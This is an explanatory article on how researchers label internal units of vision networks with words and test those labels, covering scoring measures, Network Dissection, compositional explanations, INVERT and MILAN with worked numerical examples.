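# Describing the Internal Features of Vision Models in Words, and Testing the Descriptions

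## What a label on part of a vision model claims

Describing the internal features of a vision model means labeling parts of an image-recognition network with words, phrases or sentences that state what each part responds to. One part might be labeled "dog", another "striped fabric". This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. In the mid-2010s, computer vision researchers began matching single neurons to objects and textures in photographs. Language models now write many of the labels, but checking them has lagged behind. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) gathered the tests that 19 studies had applied to such labels and found that the papers often used very different measures and mostly gave no reason for their choice.

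### From an image to a unit

A photograph enters a network as numbers that give the red, green and blue brightness of every pixel. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these numbers. In a convolutional network, the first layer slides small filters, each a square of weights, over the picture. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the values beneath them, adds up the products and usually replaces a negative total with zero. The results form a map of where the filter's pattern occurs in the picture. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and so on, often for dozens of layers. Early filters tend to respond to edges and colours, and later ones to textures, parts of objects and whole objects. The last layer gives a score for each class, such as "tabby cat" or "school bus". A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the picture into square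 patches, represents each patch as a list of numbers and mixes information between patches from layer to layer.

The numbers that a layer produces are its activations. Strictly, a neuron is the unit that produces one activation. A channel is the whole map of activations that one filter produces, and many vision papers also call it a neuron because all its values come from the same filter. Researchers usually reduce the map to one number per image, either its average or its maximum. A direction is a weighted sum of several neurons. For example, if one neuron gives 2 and another gives 1, a direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 gives 2.0. A layer has infinitely many directions, and a concept may lie along one that matches no single neuron.

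A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding useful directions without deciding on the concepts beforehand. It is a small second network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. In the form that *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) sets out, it rebuilds the layer's activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·n₁ + f₂(x)·n₂ + f₃(x)·n₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each n is a direction of length one, and each f(x) is the strength of that direction for a given image. Training penalizes both the squared error of the rebuilt activation and the total size of the strengths. The penalty on size pushes most strengths to zero, so the autoencoder rebuilds the activation for any one image from a few directions out of a long list. Each direction on the list is called a latent, and f(x) is its activation.

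Neurons, channels, directions and SAE latents can each give one number per image. Oikarinen and colleagues call anything of this kind a "unit", and the methods for labelling and testing mostly work the same way for all of them.

### Why people want words, and where the words come from

Suppose a classifier of wildlife photographs relies heavily on one unit when it answers "wolf". That is reasonable if the unit responds to wolves' faces, but if it responds to snow, the classifier will probably miss wolves in summer and mistake huskies in snow for wolves. An engineer with an accurate label for the unit could foresee both errors. Oikarinen and colleagues give safety and reliability as examples of the eventual purposes of labels, but consider that goal too vague to measure. They propose a narrower goal, that a label should be a human-readable approximation of the function that maps an image to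 the unit's activation.

To label a unit, a researcher usually starts with a probing dataset, often tens of thousands of images. The researcher passes every image through the network, records the unit's response to each, and looks at the ten or twenty images with the highest responses, called the unit's top-activating images. If nearly all of them show dogs, the unit gets the label "dog". A language model can inspect the images instead. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, describe the same routine for text, where a language model reads the fragments that activate a neuron most and proposes a label such as "legal clauses".

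Researchers often test labels on strongly activating images too. Perhaps the most common check, according to Oikarinen and colleagues, is to show human raters some of these images and ask whether the label fits them. This takes little effort because nobody has to look at the other images. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise testing a label on different images from the ones used to come up with it.

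### Three things a label can mean

Someone who labels a unit "dog" may mean only that dogs appear in its top-activating images. This is a weak claim, because every unit whose activation varies has top-activating images, and people are good at finding a common theme. Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, point to reports in which interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, produced plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that apparently predicted the people's emotions. They had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Labelling is open to the same mistake, because with thousands of units and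 a whole dictionary to choose from, some word will fit some unit's top images by chance.

A much stronger reading of "dog" is that the unit's response is high on every image with a dog and low on every image without one. Top-activating images are poor evidence for this, because the claim also covers the thousands of images that nobody looked at. Oikarinen and colleagues cite a 2021 study of BERT, a language model, in which neurons looked interpretable from their top inputs on one dataset but seemed to do something completely different on another. They attribute this partly to the choice of dataset and partly to looking only at the top inputs.

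One direct test of the stronger reading is simulation, which means predicting the unit's responses from the label alone and comparing them with the real responses. A group at OpenAI did this in 2023 for GPT-2 XL, an older language model, using another language model as the predictor. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Bad labels may be only part of the reason. Some neurons may have no short description, and the predicting model also makes errors, which Feldhus and Kopf describe as a general weakness of the method.

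The label may instead mean that the network uses "dog" in reaching its output. This calls for an output-based description, which states how the unit affects the output, whereas an input-based description states which images activate it. The two can differ. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the output towards the name "John". It does so for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. Similarly, a unit in an image classifier could track dogs reliably while the later layers gave it almost no weight. The only way to find out is to change something and observe the result.

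### Scoring four labels on six images

Comparing a label with a unit on all images requires two vectors, each with one entry per image in the probing dataset. The activation vector holds the unit's responses. The concept vector records whether the labelled concept is present in each image, or how likely it is to be present. If four out of five raters see a dog in an image, the entry for "dog" is 0.8.

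Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a probing dataset of six images, in order: dog, cat, dog, bear, monkey, flamingo. A hypothetical unit activates only on the pets, so its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0).

Recall is the fraction of strongly activating images that contain the concept. Three images strongly activate the unit and two of them show dogs, so "dog" has a recall of 2/3. Precision is the fraction of images containing the concept that strongly activate the unit. Those two are the only dog images, so precision is 2/2, or 1. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both contain the concept and strongly activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one of these. For "dog", IoU is also 2/3.

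The Pearson correlation measures whether the two lists rise and fall together. It equals the average product of the two lists minus the product of their averages, all divided by the product of their standard deviations. For "dog", the average product is 2/6 and the averages are 1/2 and 1/3, so the numerator is 2/6 − 1/6 = 1/6. The standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.47, which gives a correlation of 0.71. A perfect match gives 1, no linear relation gives 0, and a perfect opposite gives −1.

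| Label | Concept vector | Recall | Precision | IoU | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| cat | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| pet | (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | undefined |

The correlation for "animal" is undefined because its concept vector never varies, so the formula divides by a standard deviation of zero. This result is fair, since a label that fits every image in the dataset cannot help anyone predict which ones will activate the unit.

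The label "animal" still has perfect recall. A rater who is shown the three activating images and asked "are these animals?" will say yes three times, and will never see the bear that failed to activate the unit. So the usual test with human raters, which amounts to measuring recall, cannot distinguish a correct label from one that is too broad. Precision has the opposite fault, since "dog" and "cat" have perfect precision but are too narrow. IoU and correlation are both highest for "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues based two sanity tests for measures on this contrast.

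The terms "precision" and "recall" can be confusing because a few papers swap them. Here the label is the prediction and the unit's activation is the truth. Anyone who instead treats the unit as a dog detector, and the presence of a dog as the truth, will call the first column precision and the second recall.

Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Papers differ on which cases count as positive. Some use the images that activate the unit as positives and rank images by the concept vector, which gives "dog" 0.83 and "animal" 0.5, the same as random guessing. Others use the images that contain the concept as positives and rank images by activation. "Dog" then gets 0.88, and "animal" gets no score because every image contains an animal, so there are no negatives.

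Real activations are rarely exactly 0 or 1, so recall, precision and IoU need a cut-off. Researchers commonly count the top few per cent of a unit's responses as "strong". Correlation doesn't need a cut-off because it can use the activations directly.

### Concept vectors from image–text models

Six images can be labelled by hand, but fifty thousand images and several thousand candidate words are too many, so many methods use an image–text model to fill in the concept vector. The best-known such models are CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, and Google's later SigLIP. They have one network for images and another for text, and both networks output lists of numbers of the same length. In the version of CLIP that *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* examines, the image network is a vision transformer followed by a linear projection, a table of weights that converts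 the transformer's output into the shared format. Training on large numbers of captioned images moves the list for each picture closer to the list for its own caption and further from the lists for other captions. After training, the similarity between an image and the text "a photo of a dog" serves as a score for how well the text fits. Scoring every image in the probing dataset gives a concept vector for "dog", and the same can be done quickly for any other phrase. Errors in the model's scores carry over into the concept vector. If the model gives an empty kennel a high score for "dog", a good label will look worse than it is, or a unit for kennels will look like a unit for dogs. CLIP's raw similarities are also not probabilities, and need rescaling before they can be read as "present" or "absent".

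### Units that respond to several things

A single word may fail to describe a unit because the unit is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

When a unit responds to more than one kind of image, whether a label looks right can depend on the cut-off for a strong response. Imagine 1,000 images, of which 50 show cat faces and 50 show car fronts. A unit's response is 10 to every cat, 6 to every car and 0 to the rest. If the top 5% of responses count as strong, only the cats are included, and the label "cat" has a recall and a precision of 1. If the top 10% count, recall falls to 0.5 because "cat" covers only half of the strong responses. The correlation, which needs no cut-off, is 0.85 for "cat" and 0.97 for "cat or car front". The twenty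 top-activating images all show cats, so someone who looked only at those would miss the unit's response to cars.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition, in which a network that represents more concepts than it has neurons stores them along overlapping directions, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. But this is only a possible explanation, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three other ways neurons could respond to unrelated things. One is that the concepts lie along directions that do not overlap but also do not line up with the neurons.

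Superposition gave researchers a reason to study SAE latents instead of neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and gave the cat-and-car neuron as its vision example. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports this with evidence from AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. It compared AlexNet's neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most, and found that the neurons gave explanations that were less complete and harder to understand.

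Researchers now openly dispute whether neurons or SAE latents are the better unit. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own examples. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and co-wrote the 2020 paper that introduced some of those examples. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, he puts the figure at 99 to 100%. In smaller versions one neuron covered a broad concept, such as all cars, while larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. This is the most relevant evidence for vision, and it weakens the case that neurons must be tangled. It is less useful for labeling a network with the older design, whose late layers are still messy when he retrains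 it.

The other recent findings in favour of neurons come from language models. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the share depends on how weak an activation one counts, which is the cat-and-car problem again. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their figure describes what neurons add to the output, so neurons could still activate on unrelated inputs. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents. In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concede that some neurons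 are polysemantic, and that the classification can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

Chris Potts of Stanford University regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token, roughly a word, to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within a family, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Feldhus and Kopf cite work in which SAE latents did worse than linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a layer's activations to detect a chosen concept. Directions in general are not a reliable alternative either. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely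 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, added the same direction to a language model's activations at four different strengths and steered the model towards four different tasks.

Researchers can measure how far a unit in a vision model has a single theme before anyone proposes a word for it. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines a score for this that works for both neurons and SAE latents. The score uses a large and varied set of images and weights each by how strongly it activates the unit, because no fixed number of top images suits both specialised and broad units.

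Even the cat-and-car neuron may have a single theme. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. The labels "V shape" and "cat face or car front" fit the photographs of cats and cars equally well. A picture of a V-neck jumper or an open book seen from the end could distinguish them, because it should activate the neuron if Cammarata is right but not if he is wrong.

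## Network Dissection: matching neurons to images labelled pixel by pixel

Perhaps the earliest automated labels for single neurons in vision models came from photographs that people had annotated by hand. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) gathered photographs with the outline of each object, part and material marked, and compared these outlines with the areas of each photograph that activated a given channel. Later methods have mostly replaced the hand-made annotations, but they still use its score, intersection over union (IoU).

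### How a channel gets its label

The probing dataset, Broden (Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset), merges five older collections and covers 1,197 concepts: 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. (These add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to two categories.) Most concepts come with masks that mark the exact pixels where they appear. Scene and texture labels apply to a whole image, and software assigned the colours. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's left front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Each colour has 59,250 example images on average, while each scene has only 38.

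For each channel, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and find the activation that only 0.5% of all positions in all images exceed. This value is the channel's threshold.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the masks. A map in AlexNet's last convolutional layer has only 13 by 13 positions, so most pixels get a weighted average of the nearest positions (bilinear interpolation).
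3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the channel's active area, M.
4. Compare the active area with the mask L of every concept:

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over all images that have at least one label from the concept's category. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the channel's label, and if that IoU is above 0.04, Bau and colleagues count the channel as a detector. They rate a whole layer by its "unique detectors", the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. A different cut-off changes these counts, but they found that the ranking of networks stays the same.

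### What a score of 0.04 allows

A hypothetical probing dataset of 1,000 images, each 100 by 100 pixels, has 10 million pixels. The threshold gives a unit an active area of about 50,000 pixels. Dogs cover 60,000 pixels, and 5,000 of those lie in the active area. The union is 50,000 + 60,000 − 5,000 = 105,000 pixels, so the IoU is 5,000 / 105,000, or 0.048. The unit counts as a dog detector even though 90% of its active area lies outside the dogs and it is inactive on 92% of the dog pixels.

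This is still far better than chance. If the locations of dogs and active areas were independent, they would share about 300 pixels, for an IoU of 0.003. Differences in size also lower the score. A unit that responds only to dogs' noses will overlap little with masks of whole dogs, and no unit with an active area of 50,000 pixels can score above 0.1 on a concept that covers 500,000. Passing the cut-off is therefore good evidence that the unit has something to do with dogs, though "dog" may still be a poor description of it.

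Measurements on real networks resemble the invented example. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) calculated the share of a unit's active area that lies inside its label, which is recall counted in pixels. For Network Dissection's labels on ResNet-18, the average IoU was 0.05 and the average share was 0.14. On DenseNet-161, a much deeper network, the share was 0.07. The best detectors score higher, such as a train detector with an IoU of 0.293 shown on the project page of Bau and colleagues. If trains and the active area covered equally many pixels, 45% of that unit's active area would lie on trains.

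Human raters judged the labels more favourably, though they saw only the 15 image patches that activated each unit most. Bau and colleagues asked them whether the label described most of those patches, using units from an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The test covered only units that people had already found interpretable. Raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of labels written by people.

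### Comparing layers and networks

In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, while more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer. Deeper designs had more unique detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet (another name for Inception v1) and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places, a collection of scene photographs, had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, whose 1,000 classes are mostly objects. Bau and colleagues suggest that detecting the many objects in a scene helps a network recognise it. Part of the difference may come from Broden, which draws heavily on scene photographs.

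The training task affected which detectors a network developed. Networks trained on tasks without human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network trained to colour in grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Retraining can also change a unit's label. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer version of the paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained an ImageNet network on Places, and a unit for white dogs became a unit for waterfalls. Just over half of the 256 units in that layer kept their labels.

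### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single neurons. Earlier work had found that individual neurons in the higher layers were no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. If that were right, being able to label a neuron would not distinguish it from a random combination.

Bau and colleagues took the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and replaced each one with a weighted sum of all 256, using weights that together formed a random rotation. A rotation loses no information, because the next layer can reverse it. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and partial rotations caused smaller drops. If all directions were equally interpretable, the number would have stayed about the same. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on the rotated activations and reached an accuracy of 51.7%, against 51.9% without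 rotation. Two networks can therefore be almost equally accurate while one has far fewer units that match a word.

The result shows that AlexNet's neurons are better than random directions, but not that they are the best directions. As noted earlier, AlexNet's principal components gave better explanations than its neurons.

The rotated units were also early evidence that a unit's top-activating images can overstate how well it matches a concept. For some concepts, such as heads, Zhou and colleagues found a rotated unit whose top images looked highly consistent but whose IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the best original unit.

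### Labels made of several concepts

Network Dissection gives each unit only one concept, so it describes polysemantic units poorly. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows labels that are logical formulas, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" for one unit in a ResNet-18 trained on Places. The threshold and IoU are computed as in Network Dissection, but the concept mask covers the pixels where the formula is true.

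*Compositional Explanations* uses a beam search because there are too many formulas to try them all. Its 1,105 concepts form over 200 million sets of three, even before choosing between AND, OR and NOT. The search starts from the single concepts with the highest IoU, extends each with every other concept, and keeps the ten formulas that score best. It then extends those ten in the same way, and repeats this up to a maximum formula length. The search can miss the best formula if it has already dropped a shorter formula that the best one extends. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents the first method guaranteed to find the best formula.

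The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten, and longer formulas added little. With one concept, one unit was labelled "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings, so the unit seems to respond to sports grounds in general rather than only to bullrings.

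Mu and Andreas read the ten-concept formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% described a meaningful combination, while 31% included unrelated concepts. But the concepts in a formula can seem unrelated when the unit responds to a shared feature that the dataset has no label for. In "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", for example, all three objects have vertical rails.

Some of the gain in IoU comes from length alone. In the invented example above, the label "dog" has an IoU of 0.0476. Suppose sofas cover 20,000 other pixels, of which 1,000 lie in the active area, perhaps because the dogs in the photographs often lie on sofas. The label "dog OR sofa" then has a higher IoU of 6,000 / 124,000, or 0.0484, although 95% of the sofa pixels are outside the active area. Adding a separate concept with OR raises the score whenever the ratio of that concept's pixels inside the active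 area to those outside is higher than the current IoU. When the IoU is around 0.05, many concepts can meet this condition.

### Pasting an igloo into a corridor

Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to predict mistakes. The units they labelled feed directly into the class scores, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how much the unit contributes. One unit that contributed to the class "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Another unit contributed to "swimming hole" and responded to water that was not blue. Making the water blue changed the answer to "grotto".

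Changing the water's colour had the same effect on several networks with other designs, which suggests a bias in the training photographs. Pasting in an igloo did not cause the same mistake in the other networks, so that mistake seems specific to this ResNet-18. Both cases are stronger evidence than an IoU, because someone used the label to predict a change in the output and then observed it. But they are only a few handmade examples, and a pasted igloo also changes the responses of many other units. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the labels as causal proof.

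### Beyond the strongest activations

Both methods use only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues gave evidence that the lower activations also matter. They used a clustering algorithm to divide each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and suppressed one range at a time. This changed between 9.7% and 13.8% of the network's predictions, depending on the range. Suppressing the top 0.5% changed 12.9%.

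Their method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, searches for a separate formula of three concepts for each range. A quick estimate of the highest IoU a formula could reach lets the search skip most candidates. When they tried this on the top 0.5% of activations, the number of formulas to score fell from about 40,000 per unit to 129, and the time from about an hour to less than two minutes. The results for ResNet-18 were:

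| Activations | Average IoU | Share of active area inside the label | Ranges with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, one concept | 0.05 | 0.14 | – |
| Top 0.5%, three concepts | 0.08 | 0.15 | – |
| Range 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 93% |
| Range 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 37% |
| Range 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 1% |
| Range 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Range 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0% |

The least useful labels get the highest scores. In the weakest activation range, many units get formulas such as "black OR blue OR grey", which cover so much of every image that they overlap with almost anything. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of formula from untrained networks, and concluded that the search defaults to these labels when activations are random. An IoU therefore means little without the score that a random network would get on the same range.

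In the stronger ranges the labels are informative, and they often change from one range to the next. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% of units to be polysemantic across all five ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas had found using only the highest activations, though La Rosa and colleagues stress that such judgements are subjective.

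### INVERT: class labels instead of masks

Masks take a lot of work to draw, but many datasets already have a class label for every image. In *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT, which needs only class labels. It reduces each unit's response to one number per image, so it also works for units that have no activation map. They probed units with the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, 50 for each of 1,000 classes, and added 473 broader categories such as "truck" from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning.

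INVERT ranks all images by the neuron's activation and scores a label by AUC, counting the images that contain the concept as positives. A beam search then builds formulas with AND, OR and NOT, as before.

A label can have a high AUC even when it is too narrow. If a unit responds equally to three classes of truck and to nothing else, the label "garbage truck" covers only a third of the images that activate it, but its AUC is above 0.99, because images of the other trucks make up only 100 of the 49,950 negatives. Bykov and colleagues noticed that the best-scoring label was usually a single class, and let the user set a minimum share of images that a label must cover. For one unit in ResNet-18, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" covers 0.3% of images and has an AUC of 0.96. When they required at least 1%, the search returned a formula about public transport and motor vehicles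 that covers 1.6% and has an AUC of 0.82.

One test of INVERT used the output neurons of classifiers, where the correct label is known because each neuron stands for one class. INVERT gave the right class for 73% to 87% of these neurons, depending on the network, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. The test put Network Dissection at a disadvantage because these neurons have no activation maps and the masks were only rectangles around the objects. On two networks that do produce maps, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

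INVERT also reports whether a label's AUC differs significantly from chance. With 1,473 candidate concepts, about 74 would pass the usual 5% level for a unit unrelated to all of them. The winning label's p-value is therefore convincing only after correcting for the number of candidates.

### What a fixed list leaves out

All these methods choose from a list of annotated concepts, and when the right one is missing, they return the nearest substitute. Bykov and colleagues demonstrated this with a ResNet-18 unit that INVERT had labelled "African chameleon". They added 100 watermarked images to the probing dataset, half in Chinese and half in Latin script, and labelled them by script. INVERT then labelled the unit "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit had one of the three largest weights for the class "carton", so the network was partly using Chinese watermarks to recognise cardboard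 boxes. The researchers found the true label because they already suspected watermarks and added images to test for them.

Longer formulas can make up for some missing words, as the sports grounds show, but they are harder to read. Clustered Compositional Explanations, for example, can give one unit 15 concepts in five formulas. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) note that complex labels are usually more accurate but harder to understand, and take more work to check because each concept needs its own annotations. They also found that labels from Broden scored rather poorly on ImageNet networks, probably because Broden lacks words for animal species.

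Later methods do without the fixed annotations. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) updated Network Dissection to use a segmentation model, a network that draws the masks automatically. MILAN replaced the list of concepts with a small language model that writes a description of the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and Describe-and-Dissect does the same with larger, ready-made models. CLIP-Dissect and one version of Linear Explanations still choose from a list, but they use an image–text model to determine which images each entry fits. A researcher can then test for Chinese watermarks by adding "Chinese text" to the list, provided some of the images contain it.

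## MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect: writing a caption for the images that activate a neuron

Some units respond to things that a list of concepts is unlikely to contain. One neuron in a scene classifier activates on patches of grass only when an animal is nearby. Even the formula "grass AND animal" would not describe this neuron, because Compositional Explanations applies AND to single pixels, and hardly any pixel belongs to both grass and an animal. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) used this neuron to introduce MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons). *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) later introduced Describe-and-Dissect.

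### How MILAN writes a description

For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 top-activating images and masks everything except the regions where the activation is above the neuron's 99th percentile. It describes the neuron from these masked images alone.

Ordinary image captions are poor training data for this task because each describes a whole scene in a single picture. Hernandez and colleagues therefore collected a dataset, MILANNOTATIONS, which covers about 20,000 units from seven networks: two versions each of AlexNet, ResNet-152 and the image generator BigGAN, and one of DINO, a vision transformer trained without human labels. For each unit, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, looked at the 15 images and summarised in one sentence what the highlighted regions showed. Each description took about 30 seconds.

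Hernandez and colleagues trained two models on the resulting 60,000 descriptions. The first, a captioning model, estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person who sees the set of masked images E will write the description d. An image classifier converts the highlighted part of each of the 15 images into a list of numbers, and a small recurrent network uses these lists to write the description word by word. The second, a language model that receives no images, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for an arbitrary unit.

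MILAN looks for the description with the highest pointwise mutual information (PMI):

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d)

This is high when a description is much more likely for these images than for units in general. As an invented example, suppose that all 15 images show the faces of dogs, and that the two models give these probabilities:

| Description | Probability given the images | Probability for any unit | PMI | Weighted PMI |
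|---|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.69 | −1.70 |
| dog faces | 0.08 | 0.002 | 3.69 | −1.28 |

The captioning model alone would choose "animals" because it is the more probable description. But people write "animals" for many units, so the images only double its probability. The images make "dog faces" 40 times more likely, so "dog faces" has the higher PMI.

The plain formula tends to produce clumsy phrases because it penalises common words such as "the". Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiplied log p(d) by 0.2, which gives the weighted PMI in the last column. They used this formula to score only 50 candidates, which they found by beam search with the captioning model. In the example, "dog faces" still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin. If the captioning model had given it a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.08, its weighted PMI would have been −1.98 and "animals"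 would have scored higher.

### Agreement with human descriptions

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on some of the units and compared its descriptions of the others with those of the annotators. They used BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how close two texts are, word by word. When they left one whole network out of the training data, the scores for that network were:

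| Network left out | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | Captioning model alone | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| AlexNet (Places) | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-152 (ImageNet) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-152 (Places) | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The PMI formula scored higher than the captioning model in every row, though by only 0.01 in the last. The scores for Compositional Explanations are a poor measure of its accuracy, because logical formulas don't read much like sentences.

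MILAN also transferred to unfamiliar kinds of network. After training only on convolutional networks, it scored 0.34 on the vision transformer. It scored 0.28 when trained on AlexNet and tested on ResNet-152, and 0.35 in the other direction. It scored 0.34 when trained on classifiers and tested on the image generator, and 0.27 in the other direction. On new units from a network already in its training data, it scored between 0.28 and 0.52.

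The annotators agreed with each other even less. The average BERTScore between their descriptions was between 0.17 and 0.27, depending on the network. For one ResNet-152 unit, the three descriptions were "brown snakes", "long, thin objects" and "chains, poles and animals". Each could be a fair summary of the same 15 images, but a reader would use them to make very different predictions about which other images will activate the unit.

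MILAN's higher scores do not mean that it describes units better than people do, because short, common phrases can be fairly close to many annotations at once. Its descriptions averaged 2.7 words, against 4.5 for the annotators, and drew on about 1,000 different words, against 4,600. Bai and colleagues found an extreme case in 103 ResNet-152 units, chosen because at least two of the three annotators roughly agreed. They compared several methods with the annotations on three measures of text similarity. Labelling every unit "depictions" beat MILAN, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect on the overall average of all three measures, though not in every layer. Bai and colleagues concluded that MILANNOTATIONS is too noisy to serve as the correct answer.

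Oikarinen and colleagues object to the whole approach because it assumes that each unit has one correct description. A polysemantic unit may have several, and a unit that responds to an unusual graphical pattern may have none that people would put into words.

Some of MILAN's mistakes are easy to see. It described a unit that responds to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and a unit that responds to crowds as "athletes". Its description of a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. Hernandez and colleagues regard the agreement scores as a sanity check, and argue that the real test of such a tool is whether it is useful to people. They tried three applications.

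### Removing units according to their wording

In the first application, the researchers used MILAN to describe the units of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They ranked the units by features of the descriptions' wording, such as the number of adjectives, and removed them from the network in that order, 2% at a time. Accuracy fell much faster than with random removal when they started with units whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions. It fell more slowly than with random removal when they started with units whose descriptions combined very different words, such as "animals" and "vehicles".

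The descriptions must therefore carry some information about the units, but they need not be correct, since a wrong adjective counts as much as a right one. The information may mostly be about which layer a unit is in. Descriptions with many adjectives are most common in early layers, and those with very different words in late ones. Removing early units damages the input to every later layer, which could explain why accuracy fell faster. Ranking the units within each layer separately would have tested this.

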